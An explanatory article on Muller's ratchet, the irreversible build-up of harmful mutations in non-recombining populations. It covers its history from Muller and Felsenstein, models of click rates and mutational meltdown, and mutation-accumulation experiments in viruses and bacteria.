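# Muller's ratchet: how errors build up in lineages that copy without recombining

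## What Muller's ratchet is

Muller's ratchet is the process by which a population that copies its genomes without recombining them loses, step by step, the genomes with the fewest harmful mutations. Each loss is practically irreversible and leaves the population with more damage than before. The process is named after the American geneticist Hermann Joseph Muller, who described it in 1964, and the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. Biologists use the idea to explain why so many species reproduce sexually, and why certain genomes that never mix with others, such as those of mitochondria and Y chromosomes, might decay. The reasoning requires copies made from copies, occasional errors, and some luck in which copies are copied again, but it doesn't require DNA, so one can ask whether errors also build up this way in digital things that people copy,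 including AI models.

### Copying, error and chance

A genome is an organism's complete set of genetic instructions, a long string written in four chemical letters. A mutation is a change in that string, often a copying error. Many mutations have no noticeable effect, a few help, and others damage a gene, a stretch of the string that typically holds the instructions for one protein. Biologists measure the damage as lost fitness. Fitness is the number of surviving offspring that an individual with a given genome can expect to leave, compared with its rivals. A genome's load is the number of harmful mutations it carries, or the fitness it has lost because of them.

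Natural selection is the tendency of fitter genomes to leave more copies. When it works against damaged genomes, geneticists call it purifying selection. Genetic drift is the effect of chance on which genomes get copied: a healthy animal can drown before it breeds, and a sickly one can land in a spot with plenty of food. Such accidents roughly cancel out among a million individuals of the same kind, but if there are only three, all of them may die childless in the same year.

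An asexual organism, such as a bacterium that splits in two, passes on its whole genome, so each offspring inherits every error its parent had and may acquire another. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, describe the chromosomes of such a population as indivisible blocks, so that the number of harmful mutations along any line of descent can only increase.

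A back mutation can undo a harmful mutation by changing the wrong letter back to the right one, but this is much rarer than the original harm. In a gene of 1,000 letters, each letter can change into any of three others, so there are 3,000 possible single-letter changes. Many of these would harm the gene, but once one has happened, only one of the 3,000 possible changes undoes it. *Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms* estimates that a gene regains a lost function thousands of times less often than it loses one.

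Two other processes can reduce the harm. A compensatory mutation offsets an earlier error without reversing it, as when a second change in a protein makes up for the first. Gene conversion overwrites one copy of a DNA stretch with a similar copy from the same cell. This can repair a broken gene if the cell also has an intact copy, but it can also replace the intact copy with the broken one.

In the mathematical model of *Muller's ratchet with compensatory mutations*, each mutation has some probability per generation of disappearing. Even if that probability is small, a population too large for chance to matter has a single equilibrium load. Etheridge and colleagues show that if mutations cannot disappear, the same population has infinitely many possible equilibria, each with a load one mutation higher than the last. A population that has moved to a higher equilibrium does not tend to return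 to the lower one.

### Ten genomes

In a small example, ten genomes have eight genes each, labelled A to H. One genome has no errors, three have one error, four have two and two have three. Each error reduces the remaining fitness by a tenth, so a genome with two errors has 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the fitness of an error-free one. In each generation, ten new genomes replace the old ten. Each is copied from a single parent, chosen at random with probability proportional to fitness, and one copy in four gains one new error.

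The clean genome is the only member of the least-loaded class, the group of individuals with the fewest harmful mutations at a given time. Although it is the fittest of the ten, its chance of being the parent of any one newcomer is only about 12 per cent, against 10 per cent if fitness made no difference. With ten draws, it has a 28 per cent chance of leaving no offspring and a further 11 per cent chance of leaving offspring that all have a new error. It therefore has a roughly two in five chance of vanishing in a single generation. Lively (2024), in *The Ratchet and the Red Queen*, describes the same two routes in real populations. The best individuals die by bad luck (he imagines a flood), or they breed and their young carry fresh mutations.

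If the clean genome leaves one copy, and that copy has a new error in gene C, the ratchet has clicked. The table shows the population before the click, after it, and after an exchange between two of the survivors.

| Errors in the genome | Before the click | After the click | After two genomes recombine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The most heavily loaded class can die out by chance just as easily, but ordinary mutation soon refills it from the class with one fewer harmful mutation. Only a back mutation can refill the least loaded class, and this difference in supply makes the process run one way.

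The last column shows the effect of recombination, which makes a genome from parts of two or more others, as happens when sexual organisms produce eggs and sperm. If one genome has its only error in gene C and another has its only error in gene G, they can both be cut between D and E and swap halves. The genome that gets A to D from the second and E to H from the first has no errors, and the other has both.

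The ten genomes have 18 errors in total both before and after the exchange, so recombination by itself has not repaired any. It has put two errors together in one genome and left another with none, so selection can now remove two errors with a single death.

This rescue would fail if all ten genomes had the error in gene C, because no swap among them could produce an intact C. Geneticists call such a mutation fixed, and the simulation study *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* states that recombination can generally reverse the ratchet only before a mutation is fixed. In an asexual population, fixation tends to follow the clicks, as lines die out until every living member descends from a single ancestor and has inherited all of its errors.

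How much recombination a population needs is less settled. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models plants that mostly clone themselves but occasionally reproduce sexually. A small amount of recombination kept them from collapsing under their load of harmful mutations, even though the model left out compensatory mutation and gene conversion. In *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes*, however, a simulated population of a billion gut bacteria lost fitness despite recombination. Recombination restored a mutated letter 500 times as often as mutation did, ten times the highest ratio the study gives for real bacteria. The mutations in that model were frequent and each did very little harm, so genomes with fewer errors had too small an advantage to spread before new errors arose. A little sex is probably enough against errors harmful enough for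 selection to remove, but it may fail against frequent, nearly harmless ones.

### From Muller's first argument to Felsenstein's name

Muller proposed an explanation of sex three decades before he proposed the ratchet. In *Some Genetic Aspects of Sex* (Muller, 1932), which he first gave as a lecture to American naturalists on the last day of 1931, he called sex a "luxury" because reproduction and evolution can go on without it. He argued that sex is useful because it brings together helpful mutations that arise in different individuals. If mutation A appears in one asexual line and mutation B in another, the two lines compete, and no descendant has both until B arises again within the A line. In a sexual species, A and B can spread at the same time and combine in the same descendants. In his account, asexual lines may have a temporary advantage but cannot keep up, so they appear as "end-twigs"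 on an evolutionary tree whose main branches are sexual.

In his 1932 paper, Muller reasoned that once the number of harmful genes had reached equilibrium, asexual organisms would be no less vigorous than sexual ones. That is correct for a population in which chance plays no part.

By 1964 Muller had included chance in his account. He wrote that "an asexual population incorporates a kind of ratchet mechanism", because no line in it can ever have a smaller load of mutations than its least-loaded lines have now. He added that even stronger selection could not reduce the load below that minimum, whereas drift would occasionally raise it.

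Ten years later, the population geneticist Joseph Felsenstein coined the phrase "Muller's ratchet" in *The Evolutionary Advantage of Recombination* (Felsenstein, 1974). He was trying to make sense of a long dispute in which some mathematical models gave recombination an advantage and others gave it none. He found that the models with an advantage had finite populations and the others had infinite ones. He also complained that theorists had "unjustly ignored" the ratchet, but he declined to predict how strong its effect would be, because selection, mutation and drift at many linked genes made the mathematics too hard.

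Finite numbers matter because a small population can, by chance, have no genome free of broken genes. If each of 100 genes is broken in 5 per cent of genomes, independently of the others, the share of genomes with no break is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. A population of a million then has about 6,000 clean genomes and is in no danger of running out. A population of a hundred has 0.6 on average, so it often has none. When it has none, the unbroken combination is rarer than independence predicts, a departure geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Here drift has produced it, and recombination reduces it by putting the missing combination back together.

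In a later review, *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*, Felsenstein (1988) concluded that the ratchet is a variant of Muller's 1932 argument. In both cases, recombination brings together good versions of genes that chance has left in separate genomes. In the ratchet, the good versions are the original working genes, which start out common, whereas in the older argument they are rare new improvements.

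The ratchet also differs from the error threshold in requiring a finite population. The error threshold is a critical mutation rate above which mutation overwhelms selection, even in an infinite population. The ratchet can turn at much lower mutation rates, but only where the class with the fewest harmful mutations is small enough to be lost by chance.

### Is the ratchet fast enough to explain sex?

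Sex needs explaining because asexual lineages can grow faster. Lively's chapter *Why Sex?* gives the standard calculation. In a stable population, a sexual female has on average one daughter and one son, while an asexual female with the same number of offspring has two daughters. After two generations, the sexual female has one granddaughter through her daughter, and the asexual female has four. At this rate, a clone should replace its sexual relatives within tens of generations, even in a very large population.

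The ratchet works against the clone, which collects errors that its sexual relatives can shed. But the ratchet clicks slowly in a large population, and the clone may have eliminated its sexual competitors long before its load begins to matter. Felsenstein likewise noted that John Haigh, the mathematician who in 1978 gave the ratchet its first thorough model, had found it a fairly weak force in favour of recombination under many combinations of population size, mutation rate and harm per mutation. Over much longer periods, the ratchet alone can still explain why established asexual lineages might not last.

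Lively and his student Steve Howard quantified the objection in 1994 with a simulation that tracked every individual, its infections and its new mutations. In the run without parasites that Lively describes, offspring had an average of 0.5 new harmful mutations each, and each mutation reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent. A rare clone took over in fewer than 50 generations and drove the sexual population extinct. The clone also died out from its accumulated mutations, but only after about 500 generations, roughly ten times too late to save the sexual population.

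They replied to the objection by adding parasites. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, parasites evolve to infect whichever host genotype is most common, so a clone that spreads makes itself a target. In the simulation, with infection and transmission both set at moderate strength, parasites alone did not stop the clone from replacing the sexual hosts, and its descendants then persisted at full numbers. The parasite explanation has another weakness, which had worried Lively from the start. Parasites stop harming a clone once it is rare, so it recovers, and any second clone with a different genotype can also spread. In another of their simulations, two clones introduced 100 generations apart eliminated a sexual population by generation 150.

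With parasites and the ratchet acting together, the clone, which began with 20 individuals, spread at first, though mutations were already reducing its twofold advantage. As it became common, the parasites adapted to it and its numbers crashed. It repeatedly recovered and crashed, falling lower each time. Each crash shrank the class with the fewest harmful mutations, which made the next click of the ratchet more likely. The clone finally died out in a mutational meltdown, in which growing load and shrinking numbers speed each other up, while the sexual population survived. Without mutation, sex had won outright only when parasites spread very easily and killed or sterilised nearly every host they infected. With an average of between half and one new harmful mutation per offspring, moderately damaging parasites were enough for sex to win.

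This makes a good case that a slow ratchet can matter in the short run if something else keeps reducing the clone's numbers. The case that this is how sex persists in nature is weaker, because the mutation rates are high and the published comparison sets the sexual population against only one clone at a time. Lively says only that the ratchet might eliminate new clones as quickly as mutation produces them. He also writes that nobody knows whether the two forces reinforce each other in the wild, although long-lived clones of the New Zealand snail he studies seem to occur mostly where parasites are scarce.

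*A pluralist approach to sex and recombination* (West, Lively and Read, 1999) argued that biologists should stop treating the explanations for sex as rivals, since several mechanisms may act at once and strengthen one another. Colleagues were divided, though the more than a dozen commentaries published with the paper were on the whole kinder than Lively had expected. William Hamilton, the biologist most closely associated with the parasite explanation, told Lively that the combination made sense but that he did not think the ratchet was a necessary part of it.

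## How fast the least-loaded class is lost

Whether the ratchet matters for sex, or for the survival of a clone, depends on how long a least-loaded class lasts before chance removes it. Most calculations still start from Haigh's 1978 model, which keeps the population size N fixed and gives each new genome an average of U new harmful mutations, each of which reduces fitness by a fraction s. How long the class lasts is extremely sensitive to these numbers. Doubling s can turn a ratchet that clicks every few hundred generations into one that practically never clicks.

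### Haigh's balance

In the version that Etheridge and colleagues set out, each generation replaces the one before. Each new individual picks a parent at random, and the chance of picking a given parent with k harmful mutations is proportional to (1 − s)^k. The new individual inherits all k mutations and adds a number of new ones that follows a Poisson distribution with mean U. This distribution describes how many independent events happen when only their average number is known. If the average is m, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−m) m^k/k!, so the chance of none is e^(−m).

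Suppose first that the population is so large that random fluctuations are negligible, and that the number of mutations per genome follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Selection multiplies the share of genomes with k mutations by (1 − s)^k, so the new share is proportional to [m(1 − s)]^k/k!, which is a Poisson distribution with mean m(1 − s). Mutation then adds an average of U per genome, raising the mean to m(1 − s) + U. The mean stops changing when the number selection removes, sm, equals U, so at balance the average genome carries U/s harmful mutations. The share with none is e^(−U/s), so the least-loaded class has about n₀ = N × e^(−U/s) members.

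With N = 1,000,000, U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the average genome carries 10 mutations and the least-loaded class has about 45 members. The class with one mutation has ten times as many. If U rises to 0.2, the average load only doubles, but the expected size of the least-loaded class falls to 0.002 individuals, so no stable class exists. The population would have to be 22 billion for that class to have 45 members again.

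| U | s | Average load at balance | Expected least-loaded class (N = 1,000,000) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | about 6,700 | practically no clicks |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | about 45 | a click every few hundred generations |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.002 | no stable class |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | no stable class |

### Why mild mutations can do more damage than severe ones

Halving the harm of each mutation shrinks the least-loaded class as much as doubling the mutation rate does. In an infinite population at balance, average fitness is e^(−U) whatever the value of s, because milder mutations become proportionally more common. In a finite population, however, severity matters because mild mutations spread the genomes over many classes and leave very few individuals in the best one.

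Jain (2008), in *Loss of least-loaded class in asexual populations due to drift and epistasis*, gives a bacterial example with N around a million and U = 0.003. If each mutation reduces fitness by s = 0.1 per cent, her formula predicts 10^15 generations between clicks. Halving s shortens the interval to about 5,000 generations, and halving it again shortens it to only 50. An interval of 50 generations cannot be the long-run average, because genomes gain 0.003 mutations per generation and so their load cannot keep rising faster than one mutation every 333 generations. The formula leaves out the time a population needs to settle after a click, which is long when selection is weak. Even so, the first two predictions show that halving s can greatly speed up the ratchet.

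Milder mutations also reduce fitness less per click. Lethal mutations die with their first carrier, so the mutations most dangerous to a population are between harmless and lethal. Gabriel, Lynch and Bürger (1993), in *Muller's Ratchet and Mutational Meltdowns*, simulated populations of eight adults in which offspring had an average of 0.01 new harmful mutations each. The populations lasted about 20,800 generations when each mutation cut survival by 46 per cent, 2,600 at 28 per cent, 1,300 at 10 per cent and 5,600 at 1 per cent. For populations of more than a few hundred, with at most one new mutation per genome, the most dangerous mutations cut survival by about 10 per cent or less.

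Gabriel and colleagues concluded from this that an asexual lineage might last longer without error-prone DNA repair. A DNA break that kills its carrier adds nothing to the next generation's mutational load. If faulty repair turns the break into a mild mutation, the carrier survives and passes the mutation on. The argument requires selection among whole lineages, though, because within any one lineage the individuals that repair their DNA still outbreed those that die.

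### Frequent clicks and rare clicks

In Haigh's simulations, the interval between clicks rose roughly in a straight line with the size of the least-loaded class, n₀, for classes of 1 to 25 members. His fitted formula gives an interval of 4n₀ + 7 ln(U/s) + 2/s − 20 generations, or about 380 for the class of 45. Jain simulated a similar case, with s = 0.01 and a class of 40, in which the ratchet clicked every 271 generations on average.

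Much of that wait is the time the new least-loaded class takes to shrink. When the old least-loaded class disappears, the second class takes its place, and in the example it starts with about 450 members. Mutation no longer adds members from a better class, so it shrinks towards its own balance of 45. Haigh's estimate for this phase is ln(U/s)/s generations, or 230 in the example, by which time the class still has about 70 members. A class that small does not last much longer, so in this regime of frequent clicks, the next click comes before the population has spent long at balance.

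When the least-loaded class is large, selection can repair its losses. If chance shrinks the class, it sends fewer descendants into the classes below, and the average genome comes to carry more mutations. The remaining members of the least-loaded class then face less fit competitors, and their numbers grow again. The strength of this recovery is proportional to s. Chance changes a class of n₀ members by about √n₀ individuals per generation, and over the 1/s generations that selection needs to respond, these changes add up to about √(n₀/s). They can easily wipe out the class if √(n₀/s) is as large as n₀, which happens when n₀ × s is about 1. For s = 0.01, this threshold is around 100 individuals. Far above it, a click requires a rare series of chance losses, and the wait grows exponentially with n₀ × s.

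Class size alone therefore does not determine the rate. Jain simulated three populations of 30,000, each with a least-loaded class of about 202 and an average load of 5. The interval between clicks was 1,805 generations with s = 0.001, 1,008 with s = 0.01 and 1,490 with s = 0.02. With the weakest selection, all change in the population is slow, including the mutation that empties the class. The strongest selection protects the class enough to lengthen the interval again.

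In *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, Neher and Shraiman (2012) simulated a rare click in a population of 50 million, with U = 0.1 and s = 0.01. This population differs from the one with a least-loaded class of 45 only in being fifty times larger. Its least-loaded class had 2,269 members on average. The class made short excursions above and below that size until one took it to zero within a few hundred generations. Neher and Shraiman's formula puts the average wait for such a click in the millions of generations.

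### Diffusion approximations and their limits

Mathematicians usually calculate the rate with a diffusion approximation, which replaces the whole number of individuals with a continuous quantity that changes through selection and chance. In the one that Etheridge and colleagues use, selection changes the least-loaded class by a fraction sM − U per generation, where M is the average number of mutations in the population beyond those that the least-loaded class already carries. At balance, M is U/s and selection causes no change. Because M depends on the size of every class, the standard approach is to estimate it from the least-loaded class alone. In the most useful version, M exceeds its balance value by 0.58 times the fraction of the class that is missing. If chance has halved the class, M is 0.29 above its balance value, and with s = 0.01 the class recovers by about 0.3 per cent per generation.

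Etheridge and colleagues derived a rule of thumb from this. They define γ = U/(s × ln(NU)), which is large when mutation is frequent, selection is weak and the population is small. For γ between 0.5 and 1, the interval between clicks is of the same order as n₀ generations. Below 0.5, clicks are exponentially rare, and above 1 the expected class size is too small for the method. In the population of a million with U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, γ is 0.87, so clicks should be frequent. Raising s to about 0.017 lowers γ to 0.5 and increases the expected size of the least-loaded class from 45 to about 3,000.

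The boundary at γ = 0.5 is approximate, and Etheridge and colleagues say that it moves upwards when NU is very large. NU is very large in Neher and Shraiman's example, where γ is 0.65 and n₀ × s is 23. The rule predicts a click every few thousand generations for that γ, but clicks are rare. So n₀ × s seems a safer guide than γ.

Neher and Shraiman also found that the average load responds with a delay when the least-loaded class shrinks, because the shortage has to pass down through the other classes. The delay is longer when U/s is large. The standard guess for M assumes an immediate response. Because selection actually counters the shrinkage late, the ratchet turns faster than the older formulas predict. The wait is roughly proportional to e^(α × n₀ × s), where earlier work had set α at 0.5 or 0.6. Neher and Shraiman computed α numerically by finding the likeliest path to extinction, and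 it fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as U/s rose from 1 to 30. The old values are right only near U/s = 6. Because α is in the exponent, using 0.6 instead of 0.3 when n₀ × s is 50 and U/s is 30 overstates the wait by a factor of about three million.

*Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (Metzger and Eule, 2013) gives a simpler model for rare clicks and fairly small U/s. It puts all the mutated genomes into a single class, whose mutation rate and fitness cost are chosen to match the full model at balance, and replaces individuals one at a time. This two-class model has an exact solution, which agrees closely with simulations of the full ratchet as long as the population has time to settle between clicks. The paper also gives explicit formulas for U/s of at most 2.

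More recent work has tried to replace such approximations with proofs. In *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime*, Igelbrink, González Casanova and colleagues (2023) studied a tournament version, in which a genome with fewer mutations has the same advantage whether its rival carries one more mutation or ten. The size of the least-loaded class then does not depend on any other class, which removes the main difficulty. Clicks change from frequent to exponentially rare at γ = 0.5, as in the classical model, but the waiting times differ. Igelbrink and colleagues have strong evidence for their own rule but no complete proof. Their result supports the boundary more than it supports any particular click rate in the classical model.

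In *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026) analyse the classical model directly. They start the population at Haigh's balance and calculate how far chance moves the average load and the class sizes away from it, with an error that becomes negligible as N grows. Their results again suggest that N × s × e^(−U/s), which is n₀ × s, is the decisive quantity. In one set of simulations with N = 10,000, U = 0.04 and s = 0.01, this quantity was about 1.8, and 942 of 1,000 populations clicked at least once within 2,000 generations.

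Mathematicians have proved that the ratchet in this model always clicks within a finite time, however large the population. Heinzel and colleagues write that a formula for the long-run rate "seems out of reach". They believe a constant long-run rate exists but know of no proof.

For biologists, the lack of a formula is probably a smaller problem than the lack of precise measurements. Simulations can calculate the rate for any chosen N, U and s, but nobody knows these values precisely for most organisms, and mutations differ in how much they reduce fitness. Jain points out that an error of a factor of two in U or s can determine whether the ratchet appears to operate at all.

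### What slows or halts the ratchet

Haigh's model assumes that each new mutation removes the same fraction of fitness, however many the genome already carries. If each additional mutation does more harm than the last, a pattern called synergistic epistasis, selection becomes stronger as mutations accumulate. Jain studied a version in which a genome with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)^(k^a), which is Haigh's model when a = 1. For any a above 1, the interval between clicks eventually grows faster than any power of the load, and the ratchet slows almost to a stop.

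In one of her simulations, with 256 individuals, U = 0.25, s = 0.005 and a = 2, the class with 12 mutations was the least loaded for 936 generations, and the class with 13 for 3,105. But by the time the ratchet slowed this much, even the least-loaded genomes, with 13 mutations, had only 43 per cent of their original fitness. The slowing may also not be general. Experiments have not found that harmful mutations usually compound each other in this way, and a mixture of mild and severe mutations weakens the effect.

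A finite genome has a similar effect, even if the harm per mutation stays the same. Schoenmeyr and Wilke, in *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet*, modelled genes that are either intact or broken, where a second hit on a broken gene does nothing. Each click leaves fewer genes to break, so fewer harmful mutations arise and the least-loaded class becomes larger. If the mutation rate per gene is small enough compared with s, the ratchet stops after a few clicks. If it is somewhat higher, the ratchet stops only after much of the genome is broken. In one simulation, 70 per cent of the genes broke in the first 1,000 generations and another 10 per cent in the next 100,000. An organism that needs those genes would have died long before the ratchet stopped.

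Schoenmeyr and Wilke also allowed back mutations to restore broken genes. This made little difference unless genes were restored nearly as often as they were broken, and in reality restoration is far rarer. Compensatory mutations could more plausibly counter the ratchet, because many different changes may offset the same damage. Ordinary beneficial mutations could too, by improving other parts of the genome.

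A population can offset the ratchet with a fairly small share of beneficial mutations. In the example with a least-loaded class of 45, the ratchet clicks about every 300 generations. A beneficial mutation must spread to cancel a click, and because its advantage is only about 1 per cent, it has roughly a 2 per cent chance of escaping early loss. The population therefore needs about 50 beneficial mutations per click. The least-loaded class produces some 13,500 offspring between clicks, so one beneficial mutation in every 270 births would be enough, compared with 27 new harmful mutations in the same number of births. By this rough estimate, which ignores beneficial mutations in the other classes, about 4 per cent of mutations must be beneficial. In 2012, Goyal and colleagues made the full calculation and argued that harmful and beneficial mutations can balance at any population size and mutation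 rate, and that a surprisingly small share of beneficial ones is enough.

Recombination can rebuild the lost class from the remaining genomes. Suppose that, soon after a click in the population of a million, one birth in a hundred joins the left part of one genome to the right part of another, cut at a random point. If genomes carry their mutations in different places, about 0.004 per cent of these recombinants have none, which gives one mutation-free genome every three generations. Each has a 2 per cent chance of establishing itself, so the lost class should return within about 150 generations, before the next click. In a mostly clonal population, many genomes are close relatives that share the same mutations, so fewer recombinants would be mutation-free. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* also finds that rare sex can be enough, and both results depend on mutations being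 harmful enough for selection to act on.

Recombination does much less against mutations whose effect is tiny relative to chance. In a population of 100, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.1 per cent has about a 0.9 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, compared with 1 per cent for a harmless one. Selection barely hinders it even if every gene recombines freely. With U = 0.1, nearly 0.1 such mutations would become fixed per generation despite recombination. Ruan and colleagues call this remaining decline "Ohta's ratchet", after Tomoko Ohta, the geneticist known for her theory of nearly neutral mutations. They argue that recombination alone slows the loss of fitness without stopping it, so beneficial mutations must offset the rest. The calculation for 100 individuals supports their argument for small populations. In a population of 10,000, the same mutation has practically no chance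 of becoming fixed when genes recombine freely, so recombination would be enough to stop the loss from mutations of that size.

### Mutational meltdown

All these models keep N fixed, however many harmful mutations the population carries. That is reasonable for a species that produces far more young than can survive, but only until the mutation load leaves too few survivors to maintain N. Lynch, Bürger and colleagues (1993), in *The Mutational Meltdown in Asexual Populations*, let the load reduce the number of survivors. In their model each adult has R offspring, an offspring with k mutations survives with probability (1 − s)^k, and the environment has room for K adults.

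A new clone passes through three phases. At first its members are nearly identical because they descend from one founder, so selection has little variation to act on and mutations accumulate quickly. In the second phase, the members differ in load, selection removes some of the new mutations, and the load rises at a slower, steady rate. The population does not shrink yet, because each adult still leaves more than one surviving offspring on average. The last phase begins when average survival drops to 1/R. Each adult then leaves fewer than one survivor on average, and the population shrinks. In a smaller population, chance has more influence and the members become more alike, so selection removes fewer mutations, survival falls further and the population shrinks faster. Near the end, mutations accumulate almost as fast as they arise.

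Lynch and colleagues' figures can be used to work through a case with one new mutation per offspring, s = 0.025, R = 10 and K = 100. In the first phase, which takes about 60 generations, the average load reaches 33 and survival falls to about 43 per cent. The population starts to shrink when survival reaches 10 per cent, at a load of about 91. Selection in a population of 100 removes only 42 per cent of new mutations, so the load takes another 100 generations to rise from 33 to 91. The meltdown therefore begins after roughly 160 generations, and the population dies out soon after.

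In a population of 10,000, selection would remove 67 per cent of new mutations, but this would delay the start of the meltdown only to about generation 235. Having more offspring helps to a similar degree, because survival time grows with the logarithm of R. One reason these gains are small is that at such a high mutation rate the least-loaded class disappears mainly through mutation. If five of its members each leave one offspring, the chance that all five offspring have a new mutation is about 10 per cent, whereas the chance that a class of five leaves no offspring is under 1 per cent. With U = 0.1, the chance that all five offspring have a new mutation falls below one in 100,000.

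From such simulations, Lynch and colleagues concluded that strictly asexual lineages are unlikely to last more than a few thousand generations, unless they are large enough for compensatory or back mutations to arise in time. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the harmful mutation rate, U, is one per genome per generation. When U is below 0.1, survival time in their analysis is roughly proportional to population size, so a large clone could last much longer. Estimates for particular lineages differ mostly because U is uncertain.

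Olofsson and colleagues later modelled the same decline as a branching process, in which every individual reproduces independently of the others. In the populations they studied, which mutation had already doomed, the meltdown did not set the time of extinction. Because no individual's prospects in this model depend on how many others are alive, a fall in numbers cannot weaken selection in the way that Lynch and colleagues describe. The load still rises as the population dwindles, because the fittest lines die out, but this does not hasten extinction. The feedback needs competition for a limited number of places, as in a population that is still near its ceiling when its load becomes critical. In a population already too sick to replace itself, the remaining time depends mostly on how many healthy lines are left and how quickly new mutations reach them.

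## Viruses, bacteria and yeast passed through bottlenecks

The speed of the ratchet depends on N, U and s, and experimenters can control N, the population size. Since 1990, biologists have repeatedly put viruses, bacteria and yeast through bottlenecks, generations in which very few individuals found the next population, and then measured the survivors' growth, which usually fell on average. But the strictest of these experiments are a weak test of the ratchet, because selection has almost no variation to act on when a single individual founds the next population.

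### One founder at a time

A single bacterium on a nutrient plate divides until its descendants form a visible colony, with about 33 million cells after 25 doublings. The experimenter picks one colony at random, spreads some of it thinly on a fresh plate so that single cells land apart, and waits for new colonies. Each transfer restarts the line from one cell. For a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, the equivalent of a colony is a plaque, the clear spot that the descendants of one virus particle leave in a layer of bacteria.

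Suppose the founding cell of a colony has a new mutation that slows its growth by 1 per cent. All 33 million cells in the colony inherit it, so selection has no healthier cell to favour, and the next founder will have the mutation whichever cell the experimenter picks. As *Warmer temperatures enhance beneficial mutation effects* explains, any mutation that does not kill its carrier can then become fixed almost as if it were harmless. The load of such a line grows by about U per generation, regardless of how harmful each mutation is. Researchers freeze samples during the experiment so they can later grow the ancestor beside its descendants and measure the difference.

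### Losses in φ6, *Salmonella* and *E. coli*

The evolutionary biologist Lin Chao applied this method to φ6 (phi six), a bacteriophage with a very high mutation rate. Its genome is made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and is about 13,500 letters long (Turner and Chao 2024, *Microbe Profile*). Its error rate is 2.7 to 5 per million letters (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues 2024, *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*), so one new genome in every 15 to 27 has a fresh mutation. The rate for the gut bacterium *E. coli* is 0.0025 mutations per genome, or one mutation in every 400 cells, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements.

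In 1990 Chao reported a significant loss of fitness in 20 lineages of φ6 that he had repeatedly restarted from single plaques. He concluded that beneficial, back and compensatory mutations could not stop the decline, at least over the range of losses he observed. In 2007 Christina Burch and colleagues sequenced the genomes of declining φ6 lineages. Most of the mutations were single-letter changes, scattered at random across the genome. Singhal and colleagues report that some lineages had more mutations than separate drops in fitness, so some mutations were probably harmless. Mutations with small effects outnumbered those with large ones.

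RNA viruses make so many copying errors that they might be a special case. *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe* (Andersson and Hughes, 1996) therefore tested *Salmonella*, a bacterium with a more ordinary mutation rate. After 1,700 generations with repeated bottlenecks, about 1 per cent of the 444 lineages grew noticeably more slowly. The test could detect only large drops in growth rate, so more lineages may have been damaged.

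Travis Kibota and Michael Lynch measured smaller losses in the same year. They passed each of 50 lines of *E. coli* through 300 single-cell bottlenecks, or roughly 7,500 generations if each colony grew through 25 doublings. The average loss of fitness is not enough to work out how many mutations caused it, since two mutations that each reduce fitness by 1 per cent do about the same damage as one that reduces it by 2 per cent. Kibota and Lynch distinguished these cases by also measuring how much fitness varied among the lines.

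After t generations, a line has on average Ut harmful mutations. If each reduces fitness by s, the average loss is Uts, and the variance of the loss between lines is Uts² because the number of mutations follows a Poisson distribution. Dividing the square of the average loss by the variance gives Ut, and dividing the variance by the average gives s. If the lines have lost 2 per cent of their fitness on average, a standard deviation of 1.4 per cent between them implies an average of two mutations per line, each reducing fitness by 1 per cent. A standard deviation of 2.8 per cent implies an average of half a mutation per line, each reducing fitness by 4 per cent.

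In reality, some mutations reduce fitness much more than others, which increases the variance and makes the estimated number of mutations too low, so the method gives a minimum for U. BioNumbers lists Kibota and Lynch's estimate as 1.7 harmful mutations per 10,000 genomes per generation. This is about one in fifteen of all new mutations, and implies that each line gained an average of at least 1.3 harmful mutations over the experiment. If *Salmonella* has a similar rate, about a quarter of Andersson and Hughes's lineages must have had at least one harmful mutation, although only 1 per cent grew noticeably slower.

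### What single-founder lines show about the ratchet

In Haigh's model, the class with the fewest harmful mutations disappears even though selection favours it. Single-founder lines also lose their best genomes, but selection does almost nothing to prevent it. Their decline therefore shows that harmful mutations arise often and that beneficial ones are too rare to offset them. For the ratchet to operate, harmful mutations must also accumulate while healthier individuals are still present and breeding, and the rate at which they do so can be very different from the rate in single-founder lines.

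If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, Kibota and Lynch's estimate of U implies that a single-founder line gains one about every 5,900 generations. In a population that stays at 250 cells, selection removes nearly all of them, and one becomes fixed about every 170,000 generations. In a population of 1,000, fixation practically never happens. A bacterial population with a normal mutation rate therefore has to stay very small, or pass through frequent bottlenecks, for mutations of this size to accumulate.

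Some selection remains even with a bottleneck of one cell, because the colony grows from that cell to millions before the next transfer. Suppose a mutation arises in one cell when a colony has 16 cells. If it has no effect on growth, its carriers will make up 6 per cent of the finished colony, so the next founder has a 6 per cent chance of carrying it. If the mutation makes cells divide 5 per cent faster, that chance rises to 12 per cent over the remaining 21 doublings, and if it makes them divide 5 per cent slower, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Experiments with viruses have a similar bias. Novella (2016), in *Evolution in constant environments*, notes that a virus with extremely low fitness never enters the experiment, because the researcher never picks it.

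*Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments* describes an experiment in which this bias was large. The average growth rate of 22 lines of *E. coli* fell over 80 transfers, but 10 of the lines grew faster than their ancestor after 40 transfers, and 7 still did after 80. Increases made up about 45 per cent of the statistically significant changes in growth rate. Beneficial mutations arise much less often than that, so selection inside the colonies must have favoured them.

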